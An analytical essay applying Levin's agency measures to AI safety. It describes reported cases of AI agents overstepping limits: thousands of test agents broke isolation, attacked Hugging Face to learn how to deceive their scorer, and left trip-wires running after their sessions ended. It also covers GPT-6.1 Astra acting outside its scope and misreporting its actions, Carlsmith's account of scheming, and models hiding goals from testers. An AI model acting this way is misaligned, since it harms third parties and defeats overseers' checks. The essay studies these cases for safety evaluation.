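The existing evidence for this claim has no control group. Levin's team made its discoveries in flatworms and frogs while thinking about goals, but another team with the same time and money might have made them from genes and proteins alone. A funder could test this by giving two teams equal budgets and the same problem, such as regrowing a mouse's toe. One team would look for set points and ways to train the tissue, the other would use only known genes and signals, and independent judges would compare the toes.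 Luck or talent could decide a single contest, so the funder would need to run many. Levin and Resnik expect their approach to succeed in many cases but not all, and they could make the test more demanding by naming in advance the problems on which they expect to lose.

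## Where AI systems fall on the two measures

Levin and Resnik expect their approach to apply to AI as well as to tissue. In his conversation with Perez, Levin says that current AI systems have "extremely low agency" and that engineers could build others with more. Perez thinks they have none. Levin rejects the choice between "a dumb lookup table" and something "just like us", because there are many possible minds in between.

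Levin's reasons mostly concern how engineers build AI. In a living body, molecular networks, cells and organs all solve problems. Levin's *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes today's AI as having a "flat, single-layer architecture" made of reliable parts with little agency. An organism also has to establish where its own body ends, whereas a robot's designer sets that boundary in advance. As a graduate student, Levin scratched early duck embryos so that they separated into islands of cells, and each island developed into a separate embryo. Organisms also have to keep finding energy to stay alive. They reinterpret their memories to suit new circumstances, whereas computers preserve information unchanged.

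Levin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligences*, complains that debates about AI overlook developmental biology and research on unusual minds. But his own measures are supposed to ignore what a system is made of and where it came from, so facts about its construction can't settle where it falls on them. Those facts might explain why an AI system scored low, but someone would still have to test it. In his 2022 paper, Levin wrote that modern machines are increasingly found towards the right of the persuadability spectrum. This is compatible with "extremely low agency" if a system can be easy to persuade and still pursue only small goals.

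### Editing, rewarding and instructing a model

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, adjusted during training. Suppose a travel company wants a model to write an April Fools' brochure that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

A company could change a fact its language model gives by editing the model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first scrambled the model's internal signals for the name of a landmark or person, then restored the signals one at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. The most important signals were in the middle layers of the network. Altering the weights of one such layer made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences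 worded quite differently from the one used for the edit. Like rewiring a thermostat, this method works but requires detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

The company could instead reward the model for the answers it wants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 people to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. They then trained a second network to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward. As with training a dog, they did not need to know where the model stored anything. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights. For the largest model, the reward training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used in the original training.

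The dog's own brain makes the changes when it learns, whereas a separate program calculates and makes the changes to a model's weights. Most companies switch this program off before customers use the model. Whether the model belongs beside the dog therefore depends on whether the observer counts the training program as part of it, because the finished weights don't learn from rewards without that program.

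The third option is to write "Describe the Eiffel Tower as a landmark of Rome." This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the network. It affects only one conversation, unless the company adds the sentence to the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. By Levin's rule, instruction is the best method for this behaviour.

Instructions work this well only because of the earlier reward training. When researchers asked the original GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it didn't answer. It reasonably continued the text with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Reward training therefore moved the same kind of network to the right on the persuadability spectrum.

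An instruction to a model can also do more than turning a dial, because it can change several behaviours the user didn't specify. If a user mentions that the reader is eight years old, the model will usually shorten its sentences, explain unfamiliar words and leave out a joke about income tax. But Levin reserves the right-hand end of the spectrum for systems that can understand an argument and be persuaded by it, and a model could adapt its style to a child without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

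### Whether the quality of a reason matters

Models often change their answers when someone disagrees with them. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine. They then challenged the answers, supporting the right answer when the model had been wrong and a wrong one when it had been right. Some challenges only contradicted the model, while others added a justification or a citation.

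When challenged, the models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, changing from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 per cent and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 per cent (the figures do not add up exactly because of rounding). These are shares of all cases, so they depend on how often the models started out wrong, and they do not show that good arguments worked three times as well as bad ones. If the models started out wrong 60 per cent of the time, they accepted about 73 per cent of the correct challenges and 37 per cent of the incorrect ones. If they started out wrong 80 per cent of the time, they accepted incorrect challenges more often than correct ones, at about 73 per cent compared with 54 per cent.

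Of the kinds of challenge compared, simple contradictions most often changed wrong answers to right ones, while challenges with citations most often changed right answers to wrong ones. This suggests that apparent evidence can change a model's answer even when that evidence supports a mistake.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to accept a user's objection when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. The models were also more likely to side with an objection when a user made it in reply to their answer than when they judged the answer and the objection side by side. The competing claims are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the form of the conversation. This suggests that a model may be able to recognise a bad argument and still accept it.

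Developers have since replaced the models tested in *SycEval*, and training can change how a model responds to argument. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that training a model only to resist bad persuasion made it worse at accepting good persuasion, and that training it only to accept persuasion made it worse at resisting bad persuasion. Training on both together gave the best overall results. Developers can therefore partly choose how responsive a model is to reasons, so a result for one model may not hold for the next.

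A fair test needs the same control as one on people, with good and bad reasons in the same form. For example, a model might be planning a lorry's route and have chosen a long detour to avoid a bridge. Some copies of the model then receive this message: "You should use the bridge. It carries lorries of up to 10 tonnes, and ours weighs 8." Other copies receive the same message with 12 in place of 8. The two messages have the same length, tone and confidence, but only the first gives a good reason to cross. The experimenter would use many such pairs and calculate:

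effect of content = share that change after a good reason − share that change after a bad one

If 80 per cent of the copies changed their route after the good reason and 75 per cent after the bad one, the quality of the reason would account for only 5 percentage points, and the model would mostly be responding to the contradiction. If the figures were 80 and 10 per cent, it would be responding to the reason. Some copies should receive only "You should use the bridge", to measure the effect of the contradiction alone.

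The experimenter should invent the facts, because a model that learned the right answer in training might return to it after any challenge, however bad the argument. The experimenter should also include clumsy messages with good reasons and polished ones with bad reasons. A model that ignored the argument and compared the two weights itself would still be responding to a reason, just as a person does when they check the figures before agreeing.

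Until someone tests current models this way, the evidence supports placing them to the right of the dog on the persuadability spectrum for behaviours that a sentence can change. How close they come to a person who weighs arguments well is still unclear. Their position also varies with the behaviour, as a person's does. An argument can't give a model a skill it lacks, such as reading a script that was absent from its training. For that, its developer would have to train it further.

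### Discussing, acting and aiming

Language models may be the clearest existing case in which the two measures give conflicting results. To estimate a model's cognitive light cone, it helps to separate the text it can discuss, the period it can act over, and the future states it works to bring about.

A model can describe events across an enormous span of time, from the first second of the universe to the death of the Sun, and it can compare plans for storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years. None of this counts towards its cone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says that someone who claims to care about every living being on Earth should do so actively, "not just saying it". What people say they care about is some guide to what they will do. But a model has learned to write from people who have such concerns, so it can express them whether or not it acts on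 them. We therefore learn very little about a model's cone by asking what it cares about.

The clearest evidence of a goal inside a single reply comes from a study of how a model writes rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found activity representing "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, before the model had written any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

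The researchers changed only the planned final word, and the model found other words to lead up to it. The planned word therefore resembles a set point that an experimenter can read and rewrite. It lay less than a dozen words ahead, which is perhaps a second of running time. This sets only a minimum for the size of the model's cone, but it shows that a model can have a goal without memory, tools or a body.

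Larger goals have to be tested from outside the system. Levin's method is to put a barrier between a system and its suspected goal and observe how the system responds. For example, an experimenter could ask an AI agent (a language model that can use software and act in many steps) to keep a simulated shop in business, then close the shop's usual supplier. If the agent finds another supplier, it is pursuing the goal by varied means. To measure how far ahead the agent's goal extends, the experimenter could offer stock that will sell in a week, a month or a year, and record the delay at which the agent stops planning for the sale.

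The shop's owner would have chosen the agent's goal, but this does not affect the size of the cone. Whether the agent is working towards the distant sale or only following today's list of chores matters more. The experimenter could test this by adding a chore that would ruin next month's stock, such as switching off the freezer to save electricity.

### METR's task horizon

The nearest thing to an established measurement of an AI system's reach comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Its task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The curve has this form:

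p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and k is 1, it would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 3 hours. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 would therefore shorten its horizon from 12 hours to 3.

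METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reports only "at least 16 hours". It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far the newest models exceed that limit.

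These numbers measure how much work a task contains, not how far in the future its goal lies, so they can't be read as the height of a light cone. Translating a long novel might take a person six months, with a finished manuscript as the goal, while signing a will takes a minute and settles who gets a house perhaps forty years later. A model may also finish in one hour a task that takes a person sixteen, in which case the completed work was only an hour away.

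METR's time horizon is better evidence of a model's competence than of the size of its cone, since it is based on how often the model reaches goals that people set for it. If a cone includes only the goals that a system can reliably achieve, as Chis-Ciure and Levin propose, competence limits the cone's size, and the two measurements are more closely related. Even then, METR's tasks would need consequences at different distances in time to measure the cone. Long tasks require a model to stick to a plan through many steps, so a model with a longer horizon has one less obstacle to pursuing distant goals.

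### The same weights with memory and tools

A model's cognitive light cone depends on how the model is connected to the world as well as on its weights. Suppose a grower uses one model to look after tomatoes and connects it to the greenhouse in several different ways. The model could discuss next summer's harvest equally well in every setup, but its cone could differ between them.

| Set-up | Period it can act over | Most distant state it could work towards |
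|---|---|---|
| Answers one question, with no tools | Seconds | The end of the answer |
| Advises the grower in one long conversation | Hours | A finished planting plan |
| Controls the vents until someone restarts it | Days | A steady temperature this week |
| Starts every morning by reading its own notes, and controls vents, water and orders | Months | Ripe tomatoes in August |

In the last set-up, each morning's run starts fresh, with only the notes to connect it to the day before. If someone deletes the notes, the reach falls from months to a day, even though the model's weights are unchanged. The long-term goal therefore belongs to the whole system of model, notes, tools and the timer that starts each run. A diary might similarly restore some reach to a person with severe memory loss.

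Reliability limits this growth. Suppose that every morning there is a 99 per cent chance that the model reads the notes correctly and continues the plan, and that it never recovers a plan once lost. The chance that it is still following the plan after 30 days is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. This chance falls below half after 69 days and is 37 per cent after 100. If the daily figure were 99.9 per cent, it would take almost two years to fall below half. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly enlarge a cone, and so can a weekly check by the grower.

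Tools also matter because they report results. Levin suggests in *The Space Of Possible Minds* that the users of a language model give it a "hugely powerful 'body'", since they move money and use natural resources according to what it writes. This describes the model's effects well, but those effects can extend far outside its cone, as they did for the bacteria that filled the atmosphere with oxygen. If a farmer changes his crops on a model's advice and never tells it what happened, the model cannot correct an error in the harvest. A thermometer and a message from the farmer each October would let it do so, if it could still act on them.

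Levin's complaint that designers fix a machine's boundaries in advance applies less well to AI agents, because an agent that can save files, rent computers or start other agents can extend the boundary its developer set. Agents at OpenAI did this in July 2026, against their developer's intentions.

### Agents that shared a message board

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had broken in. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a store of software that they all used. More than a thousand agents joined the resulting message board and posted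 tens of thousands of messages and files. More than half of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they wanted a general way to deceive it. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without completing their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

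The board extended the reach of individual agents, much as the notes did in the greenhouse. Resetting an agent's workspace would return the agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board. Some agents also set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information about the scorer to the board after the agents had stopped running. These agents were working towards events that would happen after their own runs ended.

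Whether the group had goals that its members lacked depends on how strictly one reads Levin. No cell in a regrowing limb represents the number of fingers to make, but the members of the message board wrote about their shared aim. Many could also have had that aim individually, because an agent with an impossible task needed a way to deceive the scorer. Similarly, drivers who clear a fallen tree from a road share a goal, but each of them already wanted to get past.

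Under Levin and Resnik's weaker condition, parts form an agent to the extent that they are integrated well enough to achieve goals that differ from their own in scale or in the kind of problem. The evidence is more favourable on this condition. Each agent was assigned to obtain one flag, whereas the group looked for a method that would work for hundreds of tasks. The group also ran experiments that a lone agent could not have used, because when an agent wrecks its own task to test an idea, only the others can benefit from the result.

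The agents were also fairly well organised, although there were conflicts and duplicated work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents whose records METR sampled at random had received work from it, directly or indirectly. Its share fell from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent as others took over during the attack, so the group did not depend entirely on one leader. Work on the attack dropped sharply when a large batch of runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR had identified. The drop seems to show a failure of persistence, but it isn't a clean test because the group also lost many ordinary members at that time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

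Some agents used arguments to recruit others for the risky experiments. One recruiter reminded an agent that it had already seen a flag obtained by cheating, so it had no score left to lose, and that its help could save hundreds of others. Agents warned another agent, which had not yet seen such a flag, not to risk its score on an untested trick. The reasons fitted each listener's situation. But nobody sent equally urgent messages with bad reasons for comparison, so the incident doesn't show how much the quality of the reasons mattered. The recruiters also chose agents that had little budget left, and those agents might have agreed to almost anything.

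Self-interest does not fully explain why agents joined the attack, because METR found that they did so partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". In some cases, agents crashed or ended their own runs while providing information to the board. This is the best evidence that the group's aim could override a member's own, but it is not conclusive, since agents that believed they were already disqualified gave up very little by doing so. The percentages are estimates, because METR's staff had only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records.

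Even if the group was an agent in Levin's sense, its light cone was small. Its effects reached another company's servers, but access to them was only a step towards the scorer. The members were trying to change the outcome of a test they were already taking, which for most of them was at most a few days away. With more agents, the group could do more work and cared about more tasks, but its goal was not much further in the future.

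## Whether the measures can serve AI safety

Anyone who used the size of their cognitive light cones to judge the danger of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have underestimated it. One such error doesn't make the measure useless, but Levin's measures would serve AI safety only if they gave developers or regulators a warning that they can't easily get from existing tests.

### What Levin and others have proposed

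Few people have proposed using either measure to assess AI safety. Doctor and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule. They want to "gauge the degree of each being's possible radius of compassion" and create only beings with a large, outward-facing one. They mainly intend this to guide how people and unfamiliar beings should treat one another, and they don't specify how large a radius would be enough.

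*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), a preprint that has not passed peer review, applies the light cone to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It starts from the economic idea of an externality, a cost that one party imposes on another without agreement. In its example, Alice's loud parties keep Bob awake. If the parties are worth $10 to her and the lost sleep costs him $20, a rational Bob will pay her about $15 to stop. If the figures are reversed, he will put up with the noise. Standard theory treats both outcomes as Bob's choice, so the externality disappears. Lyons and colleagues bring it back by defining an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its light cone. Under this definition, misalignment is a failure to enlarge the cones of people and AI systems to include their effects on one another.

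Two agents can still conflict over an effect that lies within both their cones. If two housemates keep resetting the same thermostat, one to 18 degrees and the other to 24, the room's temperature is within both their cones. Lyons and colleagues would look for a shared signal, such as a price, that leads the housemates to a bargain. The signal would resolve the conflict, and the size of the cones would contribute little. Lyons and colleagues also consider it "meaningless" to call a single agent aligned in isolation, so their theory can't be used to score one model, which a developer needs to do before a release.

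In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin calls the existing tools for predicting what minds will want "deeply insufficient", and he doesn't use either measure. He suspects that a system's own motivations may have little to do with the goals its makers tried to build in. If he is right, even a careful measurement of the goal a developer assigned could miss the goal the system actually pursues.

Levin's biology has also inspired people who build AI. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* describes a company that counts Levin among its collaborators and pursues "organic alignment", in which agents find roles in a larger whole, as cells do in a body. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, by a researcher Softmax has funded, cites Levin's work on tissues as a pattern to follow. These are ideas about how to design AI systems, but a developer would still need a way to test the result.

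### Why the measures might help

Either measure would let a developer assess a model without first deciding whether it is truly an agent. The objection that the measures count too many things as agents matters less here, because a regulator who accepts that thermostats are agents can still apply safety rules only to systems that score above a certain level.

A common scale could remain useful as technology changes. A test written for chatbots won't work on a swarm of drones or a share-trading program, but an inspector can investigate how far ahead each one's goals extend. Both measures also rely on interventions, which can show whether an agent that rents extra computers is following a fixed list of steps or finding its own way to a goal.

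The best reason to measure the light cone is that distant goals make power more useful. Suppose an agent completes one unit of work a day, and could spend two days getting a second computer that would double its output. If its goal covers three days, it would complete three units by starting work immediately, but only two if it got the computer first. If its goal covers 30 days, it would complete 30 units without the second computer and 56 with it. The longer goal also gives the agent more reason to avoid correction. If someone switched it off after one day, it would lose two units of work under the short goal and 29 under the long one.

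Joe Carlsmith develops this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls the period over which training directly rewards a model's results an "episode". A model whose goals concern only the current episode gains nothing from what happens afterwards. If a model's goals extend beyond the episode, it may predict that revealing them would lead training to change them. It then has a reason to behave well during training so that it can keep its goals and gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming. He put its probability at about 25 per cent for goal-directed systems that are trained by standard methods and understand their situation well enough to scheme.

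*What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* also argues that large-scale goals are likely to encourage a misaligned system to seek power. A commenter who tried to read the paper from the perspective of a sceptical machine-learning researcher found this argument among its least well-argued parts. The arithmetic above has the same weakness, because it shows only that power would be useful. An agent might have no way to get a second computer, or might care more about staying within its permissions than about finishing extra work.

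Carlsmith's argument also implies that a tester should measure whether a model's goals extend past the end of the episode, rather than how many days ahead they lie. A goal one day ahead extends past a ten-minute episode, while a goal a month ahead fits inside a year-long one. Two models with equally large cones could therefore have very different reasons to deceive their trainers.

### What a safety measure has to do

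A developer who wants to base a release decision on a measure needs it to meet at least four requirements:

- It is repeatable, so two laboratories testing the same system get similar results.
- It is available before deployment.
- The system can't easily distort it.
- It predicts harm.

Results on the persuadability spectrum are hard to repeat because, as Levin and Resnik accept, they depend on the observer's skill. Laboratories could agree on fixed messages, tools and working hours, but they would also need many runs because a language model can respond differently to the same message each time. If a model changes its plan in half of 100 runs, the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. With 1,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The light cone could be as repeatable if laboratories agreed on a goal, a set of tools and a cut-off, but a result from a simulated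 shop might be a poor guide to the same model's light cone in a hospital.

Persuadability is much easier to measure before deployment than the size of a cognitive light cone. A laboratory can send a model thousands of messages in an afternoon, but testing whether it pursues a goal a year ahead could delay its release by a year. Simulating that year would be faster, although the model may treat simulated time differently from real time. Customers can also enlarge a model's cone after release by giving it notes and tools, so a developer would have to measure the largest cone that customers could plausibly create.

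### The problem of direction

Predicting harm is the hardest requirement to meet, because it is unclear which end of either scale is dangerous. A system that is open to argument sits further right on the persuadability spectrum and is easier to correct, but it can also be easier to mislead. A system that ignores argument may be harmless, like a clock, or dangerous, like a fanatic who wants to convert the world.

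| After a good reason | After a bad reason | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its plan | Keeps its plan | Easy to correct and hard to mislead |
| Changes its plan | Changes its plan | Easy to correct and easy to mislead |
| Keeps its plan | Keeps its plan | Hard to correct and hard to mislead |
| Keeps its plan | Changes its plan | Hard to correct and easy to mislead |

A laboratory should report how often a model changes its plan after good reasons and how often after bad ones, not just the difference between the two rates. The difference is zero both for a gullible model that changes its plan in 90 per cent of cases after either kind of reason and for an obstinate model that does so in 5 per cent. These models need different safeguards, since the first must be protected from strangers and the second must have a reliable off switch.

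Even the model in the top row of the table could be dangerous, because whether a reason is good depends partly on the goal. If an alarm doesn't work on Tuesdays, for example, a burglar has a good reason to come on a Tuesday. A model with a harmful aim would likewise become more effective by accepting true statements about how to achieve it. Testers therefore need to include commands to stop and arguments against the aim itself.

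The spectrum also records which intervention works best, whereas safety often depends on whether a cruder one still works. Suppose two models respond best to argument, but one runs on a single computer that its owner can unplug and the other has copied itself onto computers around the world. They would have the same place on the spectrum, although only the first is easy to shut down. A developer would want a model to stop when an authorised person tells it to, whether or not the model finds the reasons convincing.

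The light cone has a similar problem. Doctor and colleagues favour large cones, while *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, a post its author calls "mostly vibes", recommends deliberately keeping advanced AI's goals narrow. A narrow goal gives an agent less reason to seek power, but the agent may then damage whatever the goal leaves out. A program that only minimised a farm's water bill for this month might let an orchard die that would have borne fruit for another 20 years. A program with a 20-year goal would water the trees, but it would also have more reason to resist being replaced. The cone's size doesn't indicate whether an agent wants what people want, since Māra, the tempter whom Doctor and colleagues compare with the bodhisattva, has concerns that extend as far as the bodhisattva's.

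### When a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. This problem arose when the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before the model's release in September 2026, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

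In some runs, Astra continued after AISI explicitly told it that any target not on a list was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because it believed the action was harmless. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but counted it as a failure to follow instructions.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias such a result in either direction. If the model believes nothing in the test is real, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, and 29.2 per cent would be too high. It may also behave better than usual because it believes people are watching. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but exceeds its authority in 30 per cent of the others. The laboratory would record a rate of 0.2 × 30 = 6 per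 cent, but the rate in real use would be 30 per cent because there would be no test to recognise.

Tests of the light cone may be especially easy for a model to recognise, because they have to simulate long periods, such as a year, in a few hours. A model with a distant goal could hide it by neglecting next year's stock in the simulated shop. It could also appear easy to correct by agreeing with every objection and returning to its plan after the test. Both tricks would make the model look safer than it is. They also require a goal that extends beyond the test, so the measurements would be least reliable for the schemers that Carlsmith describes.

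Testers can make a test harder to recognise by replaying real work with the dangerous actions disabled. They can also compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Examining a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with the planned rhyme, could reveal a goal that doesn't show in its behaviour. But a one-word goal in a couplet is far easier to find than a plan for next year, because the researchers could check their answer against the finished line.

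### Rival measures of agency

AI researchers have developed other measures, some defined much more exactly than Levin's. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to turn left because parcels are on the left. The robot is an agent under this definition if it would have learned to turn right had the parcels been on the right. A fountain that happens to spray towards the parcels is not an agent, because it would keep spraying the same way if someone moved them.

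Kenton and colleagues express this as a diagram of causes and effects, and give an experimental procedure for finding the agents in it. The procedure could help with a system like the message board, where it is unclear whether to treat each member or the whole group as the agent. A tester still has to choose the variables and decide whether adaptation through retraining counts. The procedure only determines whether something is an agent, so it can't rank two models that are both agents.

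*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. The assumed system favours actions that serve the goal but is otherwise as random as possible, so the paper calls the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means randomness. One number sets how strongly the assumed system favours the goal, and the observer chooses the value that best fits the behaviour.

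Suppose the robot can see a parcel that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Without assuming a goal, an observer would give each turn a probability of ½. If p is the probability that the best-fitting goal model gives to the turn the robot actually takes, then:

score = average of log₂(p / ½)

If the robot turns towards the parcel 90 per cent of the time, the score is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. The score would be 1 bit if the robot always turned towards the parcel, and 0 if it turned at random.

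This score is repeatable once the testers agree on the goal and the situations. The choice of situations matters. If the parcel were always on the left, a robot that could only turn left would also score 1 bit, and moving the parcel would expose the difference. The score shares the problem of direction, since a model that reliably helps its user and one that reliably robs him could score equally highly for their respective goals. The score also doesn't depend on how far off the goal is. The robot would score 0.53 bits whether the parcel was for today or for the next century, and the light cone would add that information.

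The four-part profile in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* covers more of what a regulator might want to know. It grades a system's autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. A driverless taxi would score high on autonomy and low on generality. Efficacy is an important addition for safety because harm is an effect, and Levin deliberately excludes the range of a system's effects from its light cone. Grading efficacy would have drawn attention to the access that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. But the profile only classifies systems, so a regulator would still need evidence about which combinations of grades lead to harm.

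*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's effort from its ability. The researchers estimated what each model could achieve from its performance on smaller tasks, then checked how much of that ability it used on a larger one. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. In one block-stacking exercise, a model reported that it had finished while it was still holding a block. It put the block down when told, so it had been able to take the last step. A measure of competence alone would not distinguish a model that can't do something from one that can but doesn't.

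*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of what an agent does with an examination of its internal representations. This combination is promising for models that can tell when they are being tested, because internal activity may be harder to disguise than actions. Evaluators still have to decide which goals are harmful.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

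In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its reasons concerned the model's conduct rather than any general measure of agency. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not always accurately report what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

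Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to external tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

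This trade-off complicates any measure that ranks agency by persistence or competence. An agent that tries a second route when the first is blocked shows competence in Levin's sense. If the second route runs through a server the user never authorised, the same persistence also violates the user's limits. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently got better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting limits, but one model isn't enough to show whether the two changes generally go together.

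Scope also depends on what the user has approved, which is a fact outside the agent. Suppose an agent rents a server to finish a report by Friday. It is doing its job if the user approved the expense and exceeding its authority if not. Its goal, light cone and place on the persuadability spectrum are the same in both cases. So neither measure can replace a test that compares an agent's actions with its instructions, though either might still predict which agents are likely to fail such a test.

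OpenAI's tests were available before deployment, as required, but outsiders can't yet judge whether they are repeatable. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name.

### A study of whether the measures predict misconduct

Researchers could find out whether Levin's measures add anything by using them to predict how often models exceed their authorised scope. One team would measure about 30 models from several developers, all with the same tools. It would record the following for each model:

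- the longest delay at which the model still plans for a sale in the simulated shop, in days and relative to its training episodes
- how often it changes its plan after good reasons, after bad reasons and after a plain command to stop
- its success rate on ordinary tasks, as a measure of competence.

A second team, which had not seen these results, would give every model 1,000 different tasks with written limits. Each task would offer a shortcut outside those limits, such as a password the user had left in a file but had not authorised the model to use. The team would count how often a model took the shortcut, and how often it then left this out of its report. Some tasks would also contain a message from a stranger giving the model a plausible reason to ignore the limits.

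The researchers would have to publish their predictions in advance, including the direction of each effect, because a measure that can be made to fit any result afterward would not help a developer. They might predict that models with longer reach take more shortcuts, that models open to bad reasons obey the stranger more often, and that models open to good reasons stop sooner when the user objects.

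The light cone should be judged by how much it improves on simpler predictors. Suppose a model's competence and the record of its previous version predict its rate of shortcuts to within 8 percentage points on average. Developers would have a reason to measure the light cone if adding it reduced the error to 5 points, but not if it reduced the error only to 7.9. The researchers should test these predictions on models from developers they had left out of the calculation, because models from one company tend to share training methods and faults.

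Thirty models is a small sample, however many tasks each one performs. Even if a measure had no connection with misconduct, about one such study in twenty would find a correlation stronger than 0.36, positive or negative, by chance. The researchers could strengthen the evidence by changing a model's reach directly. They could let copies of one model keep their notes for a day, a week or a month, and see whether the copies with longer reach took more shortcuts. All the copies should get the same amount of useful information, so that better notes don't make some of them more competent.

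A similar experiment could test persuasion. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which investigates whether persuasion changes AI agents' later behaviour, used the same personas for persuaded and baseline agents so that a difference in style could not explain a difference in behaviour. The proposed experiment could use this control and check whether an agent that agreed to respect a limit still respected it several tasks later, since agreement that lasted only until the next task would be of little use to a developer.

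The second team could deal with test awareness by disguising half of the tasks as ordinary work, with real documents and harmless copies of real tools. If the measures predicted misconduct only in the obvious tests, they would be useless for deployment. Even with good disguises, the tests could miss rare misconduct. A model that took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks could still take them in up to about 0.3 per cent of similar tasks. If customers gave it a million such tasks a day, it could commit as many as 3,000 violations daily.
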